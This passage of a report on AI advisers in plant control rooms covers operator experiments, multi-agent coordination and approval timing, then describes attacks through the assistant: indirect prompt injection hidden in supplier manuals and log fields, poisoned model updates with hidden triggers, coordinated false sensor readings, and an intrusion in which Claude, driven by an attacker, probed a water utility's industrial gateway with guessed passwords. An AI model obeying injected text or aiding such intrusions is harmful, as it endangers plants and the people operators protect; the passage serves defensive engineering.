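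Eye-tracking data suggest the likely cause is that the adviser drew participants' attention away from the map of the site. They spent about a fifth of their time looking at the adviser's text. In the hard scenario, they watched the map for 312 seconds, down from 386 without the adviser. They asked it only about one substantial question per session, so most of the distraction came from reading its suggestions.

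Some of the text was also wrong. The adviser told one participant that the main entrance was on the north side of the site, where there was water, and confirmed that extra armed units were available when there was only one. Participants rated the adviser as less reliable and less trustworthy after the hard scenario than after the easy one.

A better design might have avoided much of this. The adviser wrote dense text in a separate window and had no data on where the units were, so it could not suggest sending the nearest one. The task was also simple enough that people may have needed little advice.

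### Why help fades when the work gets harder

The results with AI were less favourable on harder tasks in the formaldehyde plant, in the larger dashboard study and on the defended site. The network engineers were also less satisfied with troubleshooting than with status checks. This pattern is worrying for control rooms, because operators most need help during a complicated upset.

The experiments point to at least two causes. The AI may give worse answers to harder questions, as the network chatbot did when a request needed two steps. People may also have no attention to spare for even good advice, as seems to have happened on the defended site. Better models should help with the first problem. All the language model experiments used models from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones are much more capable. But people would still have to read what a better model wrote, so the attention problem would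 remain unless the designers also made the advice shorter or better timed.

An owner could test these explanations separately by giving operators perfect advice, which experts had written in advance, during a simulated alarm flood. If performance did not improve, a better model would probably not help, and the owner would do better to improve the display, the alarms or the number of staff.

### How strong the evidence is

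The best-supported finding is that an AI recommender can help trainees respond faster to simple faults that its designers anticipated. An older nuclear experiment cited by Abbas and colleagues had a similar result. When 32 graduate students used software that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event, their errors and decision times both fell by 25%. That software also predates today's language models.

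The evidence on language models is much weaker. None of the experiments described here tested a language model assistant with licensed or working control room operators in a full plant simulator. The network study came closest to professional use, but it had no comparison group. Honeywell piloted its assistant at working plants, but the published figures show how early the assistant predicted events, not whether operators handled them better.

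Small samples make it especially hard to learn about serious failures. Suppose that 30% of people fail to control a fault without an AI and 15% fail with it. With 21 people in each group, as in the formaldehyde comparison, a standard statistical test would detect this improvement only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 120 people per group. The lack of a significant effect on failures in that study therefore does not rule out a benefit of this size or a moderate harm.

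It is also hard to predict how experienced operators would differ from students. Experienced operators may gain less from an AI adviser because they already recognise common faults, but after months of practice they might find it less distracting than the site defenders did after a short introduction. In the formaldehyde plant experiment, participants who knew more about control rooms tended to rate the AI as more helpful, but none of them was close to being an experienced operator.

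None of these experiments deliberately gave people wrong advice to see whether they would reject it. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggestions as the best available, and the language models' errors arose by chance. The experiments therefore give some evidence about whether AI helps people work, but almost none about whether an operator would stop a bad recommendation from reaching the plant.

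## Several people and AI agents sharing control: timing, authority and handover

Most of those experiments paired one person with one adviser. A control room has a crew, and some suppliers now offer separate agents for separate jobs, so several people and several agents may work on the same upset. Such a group can fail even when each member does its job properly.

Hildebrandt (2026), in *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*, examines how a crew and several AI agents could work together, using a nuclear power plant as his example. The agents and the crew share chat rooms that run alongside the ordinary control room systems. One agent tracks alarms, another finds procedures, another summarises what the crew members say to each other, and a coordinator combines the results into short briefings. The agents can read plant data but cannot operate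 the plant. Hildebrandt, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, bases his design on research into conversation, teamwork and automation. He proposes ways to test it but reports no tests.

### Answers that arrive after the plant has changed

A language model cannot take in new plant data while it is writing a response unless other software interrupts it. The first and last times in the example below are from Hildebrandt, but the pump trip is invented.

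| Time | In the plant | In the support room |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14:03 | Pump A is running | An agent reads the pump's status and starts work on an answer |
| 10:15:00 | Pump A trips | The agent is still working and has no news of the trip |
| 10:16:20 | The tank that pump A empties is filling up | The answer appears: increase the flow through pump A |

The advice was good at 10:14:03, but it is 137 seconds out of date when the operator reads it. A more accurate model could make the same mistake, because the problem is the timing. To guard against stale context, Hildebrandt recommends timestamping every reading, checking its age before using it, cancelling answers that later events have made obsolete, and warning the operator about any obsolete answers that still get through.

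The acceptable age of a reading depends on how fast the quantity changes. In the condenser case, the reflux drum takes 13.2 minutes to fall from its normal level to the trip limit. If it falls steadily, a level reading that is 137 seconds old is wrong by about a sixth of the whole drop. An operator who needs the level to within a tenth of the drop needs a reading less than about 80 seconds old. An age limit doesn't work for a pump, which can stop in an instant. The software would have to read the pump's status again just before displaying the answer, and withhold the answer if the status had changed.

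The model may be bad at deciding when to fetch new data. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on conversations where some time had passed since the last reading. It compared each model's decision to fetch new data or answer directly with what people preferred. On a scale where guessing scores 50%, no model scored above 65%, even with a timestamp on every message. Timestamps made most models fetch more often, whether or not people wanted them to.

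A general reminder that time had passed made almost no difference. Detailed examples helped a few advanced models, and further training on this task helped small open models a lot. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But ordinary software can compare two clock times, so an owner has little reason to leave the check to a model.

Another approach is to let new readings reach the model while it is still reasoning. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small language model on the video games Frogger and Snake. A version trained on games that waited for each move lost at least 97% of its score when the game ran fast. Training on a game that kept running raised the Snake score to 0.56 at the slowest of three speeds, and adding fresh observations during reasoning raised it to 0.94. At the two faster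 speeds, the fresh observations added only 0.03 and 0.05. The model did well at those speeds only after training that gradually increased the pace.

*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) found that existing Qwen models could, without special training, take in new information while reasoning, in tasks that included system monitoring. Models may therefore work from outdated information less often, but a plant would still need the final check because a pump can trip after the model finishes writing and before the operator finishes reading.

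### Agents that answer each other

Hildebrandt describes a typical room with seven agents. If the operator's question goes to all of them, each answers without seeing the other replies, which he calls a response pile-up. If each answer then prompts the other six agents to reply, 42 more messages follow. At 100 words each, the 49 messages would take about 20 minutes to read, longer than the operator has in the condenser case. Hildebrandt calls it an echo loop when agents keep replying to each other without any new need arising from the plant.

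To prevent the pile-up, he suggests addressing each question to one agent or letting a moderator choose who answers. To stop echo loops, he suggests a limit on the number of turns, a pause button and "pass" messages. An agent sends a pass message to report that it has nothing to add and why, for example because another agent has already answered or the question is outside its role. The software logs the message without prompting any replies. Pass messages also help the crew distinguish an agent with nothing to report from one that has crashed, whose silence they could otherwise mistake for agreement.

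Agents may also adopt each other's framing and stop disagreeing before anyone has checked the evidence, which Hildebrandt calls false consensus. Their agreement is even weaker evidence if they all use the same model. Kim's models diagnosed the simulated chemical plant correctly in about 65% of cases on their own. If three agents were each right that often and made independent errors, at least two would be right in about 72% of cases. If they always made the same errors, the figure would stay at 65%, and the crew would see all three agree on a wrong answer in the other 35%.

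Hildebrandt proposes a reviewer agent that challenges unsupported claims, and a table that links each claim to its evidence. The reviewer should probably run on a different model, or it may make the same errors it is meant to find. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) measures how often a group ends with the right answer when most of its agents were wrong at the start, which would be a useful way to test such a reviewer.

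Separate conversations can also produce conflicting accounts of the plant's state. In one of Hildebrandt's examples, the agents discussing a procedure assume that a pump is available, while those discussing alarms have established that it is not. Each conversation is consistent by itself. He recommends that the coordinator regularly compare the conversations and write a single summary that shows any disagreement.

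There is little evidence on how well such measures work. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared two ways for agents to share what they had learned, using simulated customer service for a shop. Neither was detectably better than no sharing, but only 8 to 17 pairs of runs in each comparison were informative, so the test could easily have missed a benefit.

Simulated crews are not yet realistic enough to replace people in tests of the controls, though they would be cheaper. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) used language models to imitate the crews in the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl accidents. The simulated crews passed 43.5% of the plausibility checks on their behaviour for Three Mile Island and 52.6% for Chernobyl.

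Hildebrandt recommends a single agent for simple questions because it is easier to test and supervise. Several agents are worth the extra coordination only when the work divides naturally, for example when one watches alarms while another follows a long procedure.

### Whose instruction counts

Two agents may give the operator conflicting recommendations, and the one that sounds more expert may not have the better evidence. Hildebrandt argues that an agent's authority should depend on the source and age of its information and on what it is allowed to do. The alarm agent can speak with authority about which alarms were active when it last checked, but not about what caused them. The procedure agent can quote an entry condition, but it should not report that the plant meets the condition unless somebody has checked the current readings.

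Agents can exceed these limits. An agent asked to find a procedure may go on to recommend a strategy, and the crew may come to rely on it for strategy. Hildebrandt proposes setting role limits and rules for escalating disputes, and leaving the decision with a named person. He also wants the software to enforce the limits through each agent's tools, since an instruction in a prompt is too weak.

People can give an assistant conflicting instructions. A shift supervisor might ask it to prepare a shutdown while an operator asks it to keep production going. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tested leading models with simulated users who had different goals and levels of authority, and found that the models did not keep their priorities stable when the goals conflicted. The scenarios were artificial, but the results give owners a reason to fix the order of authority in software rather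 than leave it to the model.

Some owners do not know whether their AI can send commands. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026), a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that 26% of operational AI deployments in industrial plants could write data or commands to control systems, and respondents were unsure about another 26%. These deployments often combine an AI platform, a cloud host and a control system vendor's equipment, and no single party documents what the combination can do. Without that record, a crew may not know that an agent has control they might need to take back.

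### Where the minutes go

Each safeguard takes time. Hildebrandt suggests reviewing a plant disturbance in fixed phases. His example has six, from recognising the event to the final briefing. If each phase took 30 seconds and a second model then spent 30 seconds assessing each one, the briefing would arrive after six minutes.

Reading and approval take time too, so the time left for checking a recommendation is:

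time to check = time left − (model + reading + approval + process response)

Process response is the time the plant takes to react to a command. The table applies the formula to the failed product pump in the distillation plant. The fault causes a trip after 12.4 minutes unless someone starts the spare pump. That figure comes from Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation, and the other durations are illustrative.

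| Minutes | Operator asks 3 minutes after the fault | Operator asks 6 minutes after the fault | Operator asks at 3 minutes and gets three recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time left before the trip | 9.4 | 6.4 | 9.4 |
| Model produces the answer | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Operator reads it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Supervisor approves | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Spare pump starts and takes effect | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
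| Left for checking | 2.4 | −0.6 | 1.4 (28 seconds each) |

An operator who asks for a recommendation at three minutes has time to look at a few trends before approving it. At six minutes, the command would come too late even if the operator approved it without checking. With three recommendations to compare, the operator has 28 seconds for each. The log would show a human approval in every case, but in the last two the operator would not have had time for a meaningful check.

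Approval can also become a formality over a whole shift. If a recommendation arrives every two minutes and a proper check takes three minutes, an operator who does nothing else can check at most two of every three recommendations.

A second approver does not help much if both people rely on the same summary from the assistant. In the first column, letting the operator start the spare pump without the supervisor would nearly double the time available for checking, from 2.4 to 4.4 minutes. The owner could then reserve the supervisor's approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as venting gas.

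Owners install a computer because it can decide faster than a person and take more factors into account. Psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that, for the same reason, a person cannot check in real time whether the computer is deciding correctly, only whether its decisions look acceptable. She concluded that if people must follow the details, the computer has to work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient.

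Software can stop late advice from reaching the operator. In *Agentic Driving Coach*, Prahlad, Fan and Kim (2026) did this for a simulated car in which a language model advises the driver. They ran three Llama models 300 times each and set each model's deadline to its slowest response time, which was 186 milliseconds for the smallest model, 250 for the middle one and 613 for the largest. If the model misses its deadline, fixed rules take over, such as braking or pulling over.

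The models still missed some deadlines because they ran more slowly in the full simulation than in the timing tests. A control room owner would therefore need to time an assistant during a simulated alarm flood as well as during normal operation. The smallest model was the fastest, but the car failed to stop at a stop sign when that model was coaching.

### Taking over when the assistant fails

Bainbridge's best-known argument is that designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave the rest to the operator, who must then handle the rare, difficult cases without the practice that the easy work used to provide. When the automation fails, something is probably wrong with the plant as well, so the operator needs more skill than usual, even though their skills may have declined.

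She describes what operators lose when they only watch. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Operators who only watch lose this skill. They also find it harder to recall their knowledge of the plant, because people remember best what they use often.

An operator who has only been watching also lacks an up-to-date sense of what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but the condenser fault would trip the plant in less time than that.

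An assistant that only gives advice leaves the operator to carry out the actions, so manual skill may survive. Diagnostic skill is more at risk because the assistant takes over that work. Bainbridge argued that people who follow computer advice react more slowly than those who work out the actions themselves, and get no practice in thinking the problem through.

Suppose the assistant has explained every upset for two years and then stops responding four minutes into the condenser fault. The operator has a half-finished diagnosis, about nine minutes and little recent practice in reading the trends unaided. The two failures may also share a cause. A power or network fault can both disturb the plant and cut off the assistant, and an alarm flood can slow the assistant by giving it much more to process.

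A partial failure may be worse than a complete one. If the connection to the plant freezes but the language model still works, the assistant will keep giving fluent answers from old data. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, and concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

Nobody has yet measured how much diagnostic skill operators lose by using a language model assistant. The experiments described earlier lasted between about an hour and two weeks, which is too short to find out. The effect probably depends on how the crew uses the assistant and how often the plant has upsets. An operator who makes a diagnosis before asking for a second opinion still gets practice, and frequent small upsets provide more of it.

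Bainbridge was also concerned about the next generation of operators. People who once ran a plant by hand can draw on that experience when they supervise its automation, but their successors cannot. Plants already have a similar problem with engineers. In Help Net Security's *The energy sector's OT cybersecurity talent is retiring* (2026), Shankar Somasundaram, who runs the security company Asimily, describes plants that still had a backup of a controller's settings but had lost the engineer who knew the reasons for them. During an outage, staff had to work out how their own process functioned.

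### How ready plants are to run by hand

If the assistant fails, the operator normally still has the usual displays and controls. A cyberattack or a large network failure could take those away too. In the SANS Institute's 2026 survey of industrial security, only 15% of 696 respondents said their critical processes could sustain safe production for more than 48 hours in manual mode, without the central control systems. Another 34% said they could do so partly, and 40% did not know, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026).

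The 40% may partly reflect who answered. Help Net Security describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, but Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* describes them as IT and security professionals. In the previous year's survey, the four most common jobs among respondents were all in security (Christopher, 2025, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*). Operators might know more about running their plants by hand. The later survey also asked about losing central control, which is much harder to cope with than losing an assistant. The 15% is therefore a warning about the last fallback rather than an estimate of how many plants could manage without AI.

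A smaller group of security leaders was far more confident. All of them expected their plants to keep running if an attacker compromised their entire office IT, and 62% expected to rely temporarily on manual controls. Yet when their organisations rehearse a cyberattack in a discussion exercise, 58% require plant managers, frontline engineers and operators to take part, while 83% require the office IT security team.

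### Drills, visible status and a defined fallback

The SANS Institute recommends testing recovery plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand. In the 2025 survey, organisations that included frontline technicians in exercises were nearly 1.7 times as likely to report strong readiness. This doesn't prove that including technicians improved readiness, because well-prepared organisations may be more likely to invite them, and respondents rated their own readiness.

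Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Practising without an assistant is much easier than practising manual control, because the owner can switch the assistant off for an hour while the rest of the control system keeps running. Some simulator drills should also switch the assistant off halfway through a fault, because taking over a half-finished diagnosis is a different task from starting one. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than responses to particular faults.

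The operator also needs to see whether the assistant is working. Hildebrandt proposes displaying each agent's status, response time, and the times of its last update and last tool result. Showing this information on the ordinary control system's screen would keep it visible if the assistant's own screen froze.

Crew members who have been busy elsewhere need a quick way to catch up. Hildebrandt proposes letting them ask what has changed since a given time, what the agents disagree about and which decisions people have already made. He also suggests a test in which a trained operator returns after an absence and has to identify the state of the plant, the open questions and any out-of-date information. If the operator cannot do this quickly, the system is not giving adequate support, even if its individual messages are good.

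A defined fallback specifies what happens when the assistant stops. If the assistant only gives advice or prepares commands, the software could cancel every command awaiting approval and direct the operator to the official procedure. An agent that changes settings itself needs a rule for each setting, because its last command may remain in force after it stops. For example, keeping the feed at 70% might be safe for hours, but leaving a drain valve open might empty a vessel in minutes.

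Some faults develop too fast for any handover. Bainbridge argued that failures that take only seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build a process without one if the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

The fallback also has to cover the assistant's return. While the assistant was unavailable, the operator may have started pumps, changed setpoints or ruled out a diagnosis, and its record of the conversation will contain none of this. It should read the current state of the plant and show the operator the changes it has recorded before giving more advice.

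## Attacks that reach the operator through the assistant

An assistant that resumes work with an out-of-date record misleads the operator by accident, but an attacker could do so deliberately and choose both the wrong diagnosis and when it appears. An intruder who wants to damage a distillation column directly has to reach the control system and learn how to send it commands. Someone who can change what the assistant reads may need to do neither, because the operator already has access to the controls. In the condenser case, the attacker would only have to get the assistant to recommend more reflux, which empties the drum sooner.

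### Who can write to what the assistant reads

An assistant for the column might depend on six kinds of input, and an attacker needs different access to corrupt each one.

| Input | What the attacker must already control | What the operator would see | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier documents | A document that somebody will file at the plant | Advice that cites a genuine-looking manual | Expert approval of the text the model will receive |
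| Maintenance notes and logs | A technician's account, or a text field that a device fills in | Advice that cites a recent work order or log entry | Fixed formats and named authors |
| Sensor values | A sensor, or the equipment that relays its readings | Plausible numbers and an explanation that fits them | An independent sensor |
| Stored plant history | The historian, or the assistant's saved notes | A claim that the present fault resembles a harmless earlier one | Tight limits on who can change old records |
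| Model updates | The supplier's training data or release process | Nothing unusual until a trigger appears | Tests after each update, and a way back to the old version |
| The assistant's network link | The server that runs the model, or the connection to it | Any answer the attacker chooses | Running the model on site, with one-way transfer to protect the plant |

Attacks through supplier documents require the least access. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), an attacker only needs to place content somewhere an agent will look, such as an email, a document or a database record. A pump manual may pass through a distributor, a contractor and a shared folder before it reaches the plant. White text on a white page is invisible to the engineer who files the manual, but the software still extracts it. Expert approval, which Mermer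 and colleagues plan for the CERN assistant, would catch the hidden text only if the expert reads what the software extracted and not just the page.

Maintenance notes come from people with legitimate accounts, so an attacker needs a stolen password or a dishonest contractor to plant text in them. Logs can also contain text that no employee wrote. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini model as they explained the actions of a program that adjusts electricity generation to demand. The attack put hostile text in the field that names the source of each reading and left the readings unchanged. All three models revealed earlier parts of their prompts, such as assumptions about grid capacity. Attempts to override their instructions worked on some models but not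 others.

The table and chart of these results disagree in places, so the experiment is better evidence that this attack route exists than of how often it works. A strict format would close most of the route, because a field that accepts only names from a fixed list cannot hold a sentence.

An attacker can plant something in an assistant's stored history months before it takes effect, and may be long gone by then. *AgentSys* (2026) points out that an innocent user can set off such an attack just by asking the agent to fetch the data. If the assistant also saves summaries of past upsets and retrieves them later, it can use one corrupted answer as evidence for the next.

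Corrupting a model update is much harder than sending a document, but a corrupted update could reach every plant that installs it. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) describes poisoned models that behave normally until a particular input triggers them. In its example, a model plays down a turbine's overheating alerts during routine diagnostics. An owner who reruns a fixed set of known faults after each update would notice a general change in the model's behaviour, but would probably miss one that appears only in response to an unknown trigger.

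An intruder at the company that hosts the model could rewrite the assistant's answers without altering any document or sensor. The intruder could also copy the plant's data. CISA and its partners warn that attackers can use a central collection of operating data to plan more targeted damage.

### Why models follow instructions in their data

Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in material a model reads, such as a document or log, so that the model follows them. The user does nothing wrong and may never see the instructions.

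Ordinary software keeps commands and data apart by their form, so a control system will not carry out a sentence that a technician typed into a comment box. A language model, however, receives the owner's rules, the operator's question, the readings and the retrieved passages as one sequence of text. Developers label the parts and train the model to give the owner's rules priority. The model usually does so, but the training does not guarantee it.

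Industrial documents make the problem worse because they are full of legitimate instructions. A shutdown procedure consists mostly of instructions to close valves and stop pumps, and the operator wants the assistant to pass them on. The model has to distinguish instructions about the plant from instructions about how to write its answer. Agents often treat retrieved content as authoritative, as *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) notes, so injected text can steer their reasoning without breaking any access control, and the log would show only a routine document search.

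A model may obey an injection even when it can recognise it. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents often identified injections when asked directly, yet still acted on the malicious instructions while using tools.

### Injection into industrial documents

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, November 2026) measured how often injections work in industrial paperwork. It tested five models on six jobs, including summarising a chemical's hazards, checking a supplier's bid, and turning sensor logs and technicians' notes into maintenance work orders. Each job had five realistic but invented documents.

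Each injected instruction had one of five aims: to replace the task, leave out information, falsify information, break the required format or leak something confidential. Watson and colleagues either hid the instruction in the document or added it to the end of the prompt. Software then searched each output for a marker showing that the attack had worked.

The injections succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%). They worked 73.2% of the time when placed at the end of the prompt and 57.0% when hidden in the document. The lower figure is more relevant to supplier documents, because a supplier cannot normally write to the prompt itself.

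Falsification was the most successful aim in every job, and it worked in 97% of trials on maintenance work orders. Watson and colleagues suggest that an instruction to falsify looks harmless because it only tells the model that some information is wrong and needs changing. Genuine correction notices contain the same kind of instruction. In a plant, an operator could read in a falsified work order that a damaged pump is fit for service.

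Three small open models followed between 84% and 90% of all injections, and GPT-4o followed 55.8%. Claude Sonnet followed 10.7% overall but 45% of those that falsified information. That 45% may be too high, because a simple search for the false value could count a warning that mentions it as a successful attack. One Claude Sonnet output used a bid's correct price of $11,040 and included a warning that the bid contained an instruction to change the price to one cent.

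Watson and colleagues also describe their experiment inconsistently. They report 3,000 trials, but the three variants they describe for each injection would make 4,500, and they call their Claude model both Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 5. They did not test any added defences or ask people to review the outputs.

### How well current models resist

The latest comparison comes from a public tracker that the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted injection best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks. Anthropic's models were close behind. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did much worse. Attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some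 AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a success rate of 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A plant owner who wants no outside connection will usually have to run an open-weight model on site, so closing the network link may make the assistant easier to fool through the documents it reads.

A low success rate over 15 attacks is also little evidence of safety against an attacker who can keep trying, such as a supplier who sends a plant hundreds of documents a year. The technology site VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model worked through a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers had broken through in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. Newer models resist better: by July, Claude Opus 5 had reduced the rate on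 a general Gray Swan test to 2.0% after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. But OpenAI had acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Adding defences can make an assistant less useful. Ying and colleagues tested a defence that marks all untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. The success rate of the strongest attack fell from 45.14% to 0.28%, but the share of tasks the agent completed without an attack also fell, from 85% to 62.5%.

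Filters that throw out suspicious documents can also keep an assistant from finishing legitimate tasks. Under one attack, an agent protected by the detection tool PromptGuard finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). An attacker could also plant an obvious injection in an emergency procedure so that the filter removes the procedure when the operator needs it.

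Developers also retrain models on attacks that worked, but training on more attacks does not always improve the defence. Help Net Security describes a test in which one automated tool found 7,132 successful attacks and another found 4,282. At its worst, the model trained on the larger collection was successfully attacked in 47.5% of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other model. The researchers suspect that many of the attacks were reworded versions of the same few tricks. An owner should therefore ask a vendor how many different techniques its tests covered, as well as how many attacks.

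Ying and colleagues propose a second model that checks every tool call against the user's request and never sees the retrieved text, so injected instructions cannot reach it directly. With this check, 0.65% of attacks succeeded, and usefulness fell by only 1.45% on average. The method is better suited to agents that take actions than to assistants that give advice, because an assistant that has read a corrupted manual may give the operator dangerous advice while making only legitimate tool calls.

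### False readings and convincing explanations

An attacker who can falsify measurements can mislead the operator without injecting instructions into the assistant, because the assistant can follow its rules perfectly and still write a convincing but false description of the plant's state.

*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) is about crowd counters, but it takes its four types of attack from industrial control and smart metering. An attacker can replay old readings, add an error that grows slowly, multiply readings by a constant, or coordinate changes across several sensors. The last type is the hardest to detect because the false readings can be consistent with each other.

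The reflux drum shows why. Suppose 10 units of liquid enter each minute and 12 leave, so the level is falling. If the attacker freezes only the level reading, software can compare it with the flows and find a discrepancy of 2 units a minute:

inflow − outflow − change in level = 10 − 12 − 0 = −2

If the attacker also changes the inflow reading to 12, the result is zero. The three readings now match a drum with a steady level, while the real drum is draining.

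Conventional control rooms are vulnerable too. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes an attack on a water treatment testbed that raises the reading of a tank's level sensor without changing the real level. The ordinary controller then keeps a pump running until the tank is empty, which can burn out the pump. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) describes an attack on PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University, in which false signals are meant to make it appear to operators and automated systems that the reactor has shut down while it is still at high power. The scenario assumes that an AI model receives the same data as the operators, so it offers no independent view.

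A conventional display would show the operator a false number, and an assistant would add a reason to believe it. Raval and colleagues tested this on data from the German grid by adding 600 megawatts to each demand reading for ten hourly steps. The program that managed generation gradually shifted its estimate of demand by up to 490 megawatts. In the last step, actual demand was 52,180 megawatts but the reading was 52,780. GPT-4o explained the program's decision to increase generation as a routine response to a small rise in demand. None of the 30 explanations from the three models included any doubt about the readings.

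The test was hard for the models. Raval and colleagues asked them for one sentence on why the program had acted and told them to focus on practical implications, not the mathematics. The prompt covered only a single step, so the models could not see the longer trend. The program's estimates were also already off by about 403 megawatts in normal operation. Raval and colleagues did not check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught the change. The models were old, and the experiment included no human operators, so it cannot show whether the explanations would have fooled one.

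A better model might detect a sudden jump if it were given the trend, but no model can detect well-coordinated false readings from those readings alone. Raval and colleagues suggest giving the model a second demand estimate from an independent source and instructing it to report any disagreement, though they did not test this. A safety instrumented system with its own sensors would still trip the column when the real drum level reached the limit.

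### The intrusion at a Mexican water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations with the help of commercial AI models. One victim was the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. The industrial security company Dragos analysed more than 350 files from the campaign, most of them malicious scripts written by AI, and published the main account, *AI in the Breach*.

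The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and had Claude explore it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between the plant's control equipment and the office network. Nobody had told it to look for industrial systems, but it recognised the server as a valuable target. It read the vendor's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically against the login page. None of the passwords worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems by any other route.

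OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote reports in Spanish, while Claude did most of the technical work, including writing a 17,000-line attack program. Dragos found nothing new in the techniques. The AI mainly saved time, cutting tool-building from days or weeks to hours. It also supplied knowledge of industrial systems that the attacker did not appear to have. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), a 7 May entry in its AI incident database, also records an attempted breach of the control systems.

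The case is evidence about attackers using AI, not about a compromised assistant. It still matters to an owner installing an assistant, because the assistant needs the same kind of connection between plant and office that Claude identified as a target.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of an attack on a plant through an operator's assistant. This is only mildly reassuring, because few plants have used such assistants for long and an attack could look like an ordinary hallucination. An investigator would need the exact prompt, the retrieved passages and the readings behind the advice to tell the two apart, so an owner who does not keep these records might never learn that an attack had happened.

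### Network and data defences

CISA and its partners recommend one-way transfers where plant data must reach business networks. Some owners enforce this with a data diode, whose hardware can carry signals in only one direction. The assistant then works from a copy of the plant's data, and an intruder who takes over the assistant cannot use that connection to reach the controllers.

With one-way transfer, the assistant can look up only data the plant has already sent. The transfer also does not stop false readings from reaching the assistant, or bad advice from affecting the plant when the operator acts on it.

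Read-only access has a similar limit, since a hijacked agent can still recommend a change it cannot make itself. The control system should enforce the restriction through the agent's account, not its prompt.

Each agent should also have its own account. If an agent uses the operator's login, the log will attribute the agent's requests to the operator. CISA and its partners recommend that logs identify the AI separately from users and other machines. Separate accounts would also let a crew cut off one suspicious agent without locking anyone out.

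The US National Security Agency's October 2026 guidance extends this approach, called zero trust, to every user, device and connection. As the news site ExecutiveGov explains, zero trust assumes that an attacker may already be inside the network, so the system keeps verifying all three. An assistant manipulated through a document would still pass these checks, because its account and connection are genuine.

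The operator's screen could label each part of an answer as a live reading, an approved procedure, a technician's note or the model's own inference. Ordinary software has to attach these labels, because malicious text in a note could cause the model to label that note an approved procedure. Software could also use the labels to stop a note from overriding a procedure, and store them with the answer for any later investigation.

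The best defence against falsified readings is a measurement that the attacker does not control. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against alternatives such as vibration, temperature, voltage and their own senses. For the reflux drum, someone could read a gauge on the vessel and radio the level to the control room. A second electronic sensor helps only if its signal takes a separate path, because an attacker who controls a shared gateway can falsify both readings. The operator may not have time to send anyone before a trip, so the owner would do better to wire an independent level reading to the control room in advance.

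## Checking a proposed action before it reaches the plant

An independent level reading protects the plant only if someone compares it with the assistant's advice, and an operator with a draining drum may have only a minute or two to do so. Most engineering proposals therefore have software do part of the checking. The language model proposes an action, such as cutting the feed to 70%, and something other than the model decides whether the action may go ahead. Action validation is any such check on a supervisory action before it takes effect. The check can come before the operator sees the proposed action, after the operator approves it, or both.

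Misra and colleagues argue that safety depends on the proposed action rather than on the answer around it. The most basic check is whether the control system could carry out the command, such as whether the pump exists and the new setpoint lies within its permitted range. This check catches nonsensical commands but not valid commands that cause harm. In one fault that Vyas and Mercangöz simulated on their distillation plant, the reflux drum was leaking and an agent lowered the setpoint for the drum's level. The command was valid, but it made the level controller draw off more liquid. The plant tripped at about 23 minutes, whereas it would have lasted about 46 with no agent.

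### Fixed rules

ADMIT, a rule system that Misra and colleagues developed, requires the model to submit a structured record with every action. The record contains the evidence, the hazard, the checks already made and the reason for acting. Ordinary software then puts the record through a series of gates.

| Gate | What the software tests | Example of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
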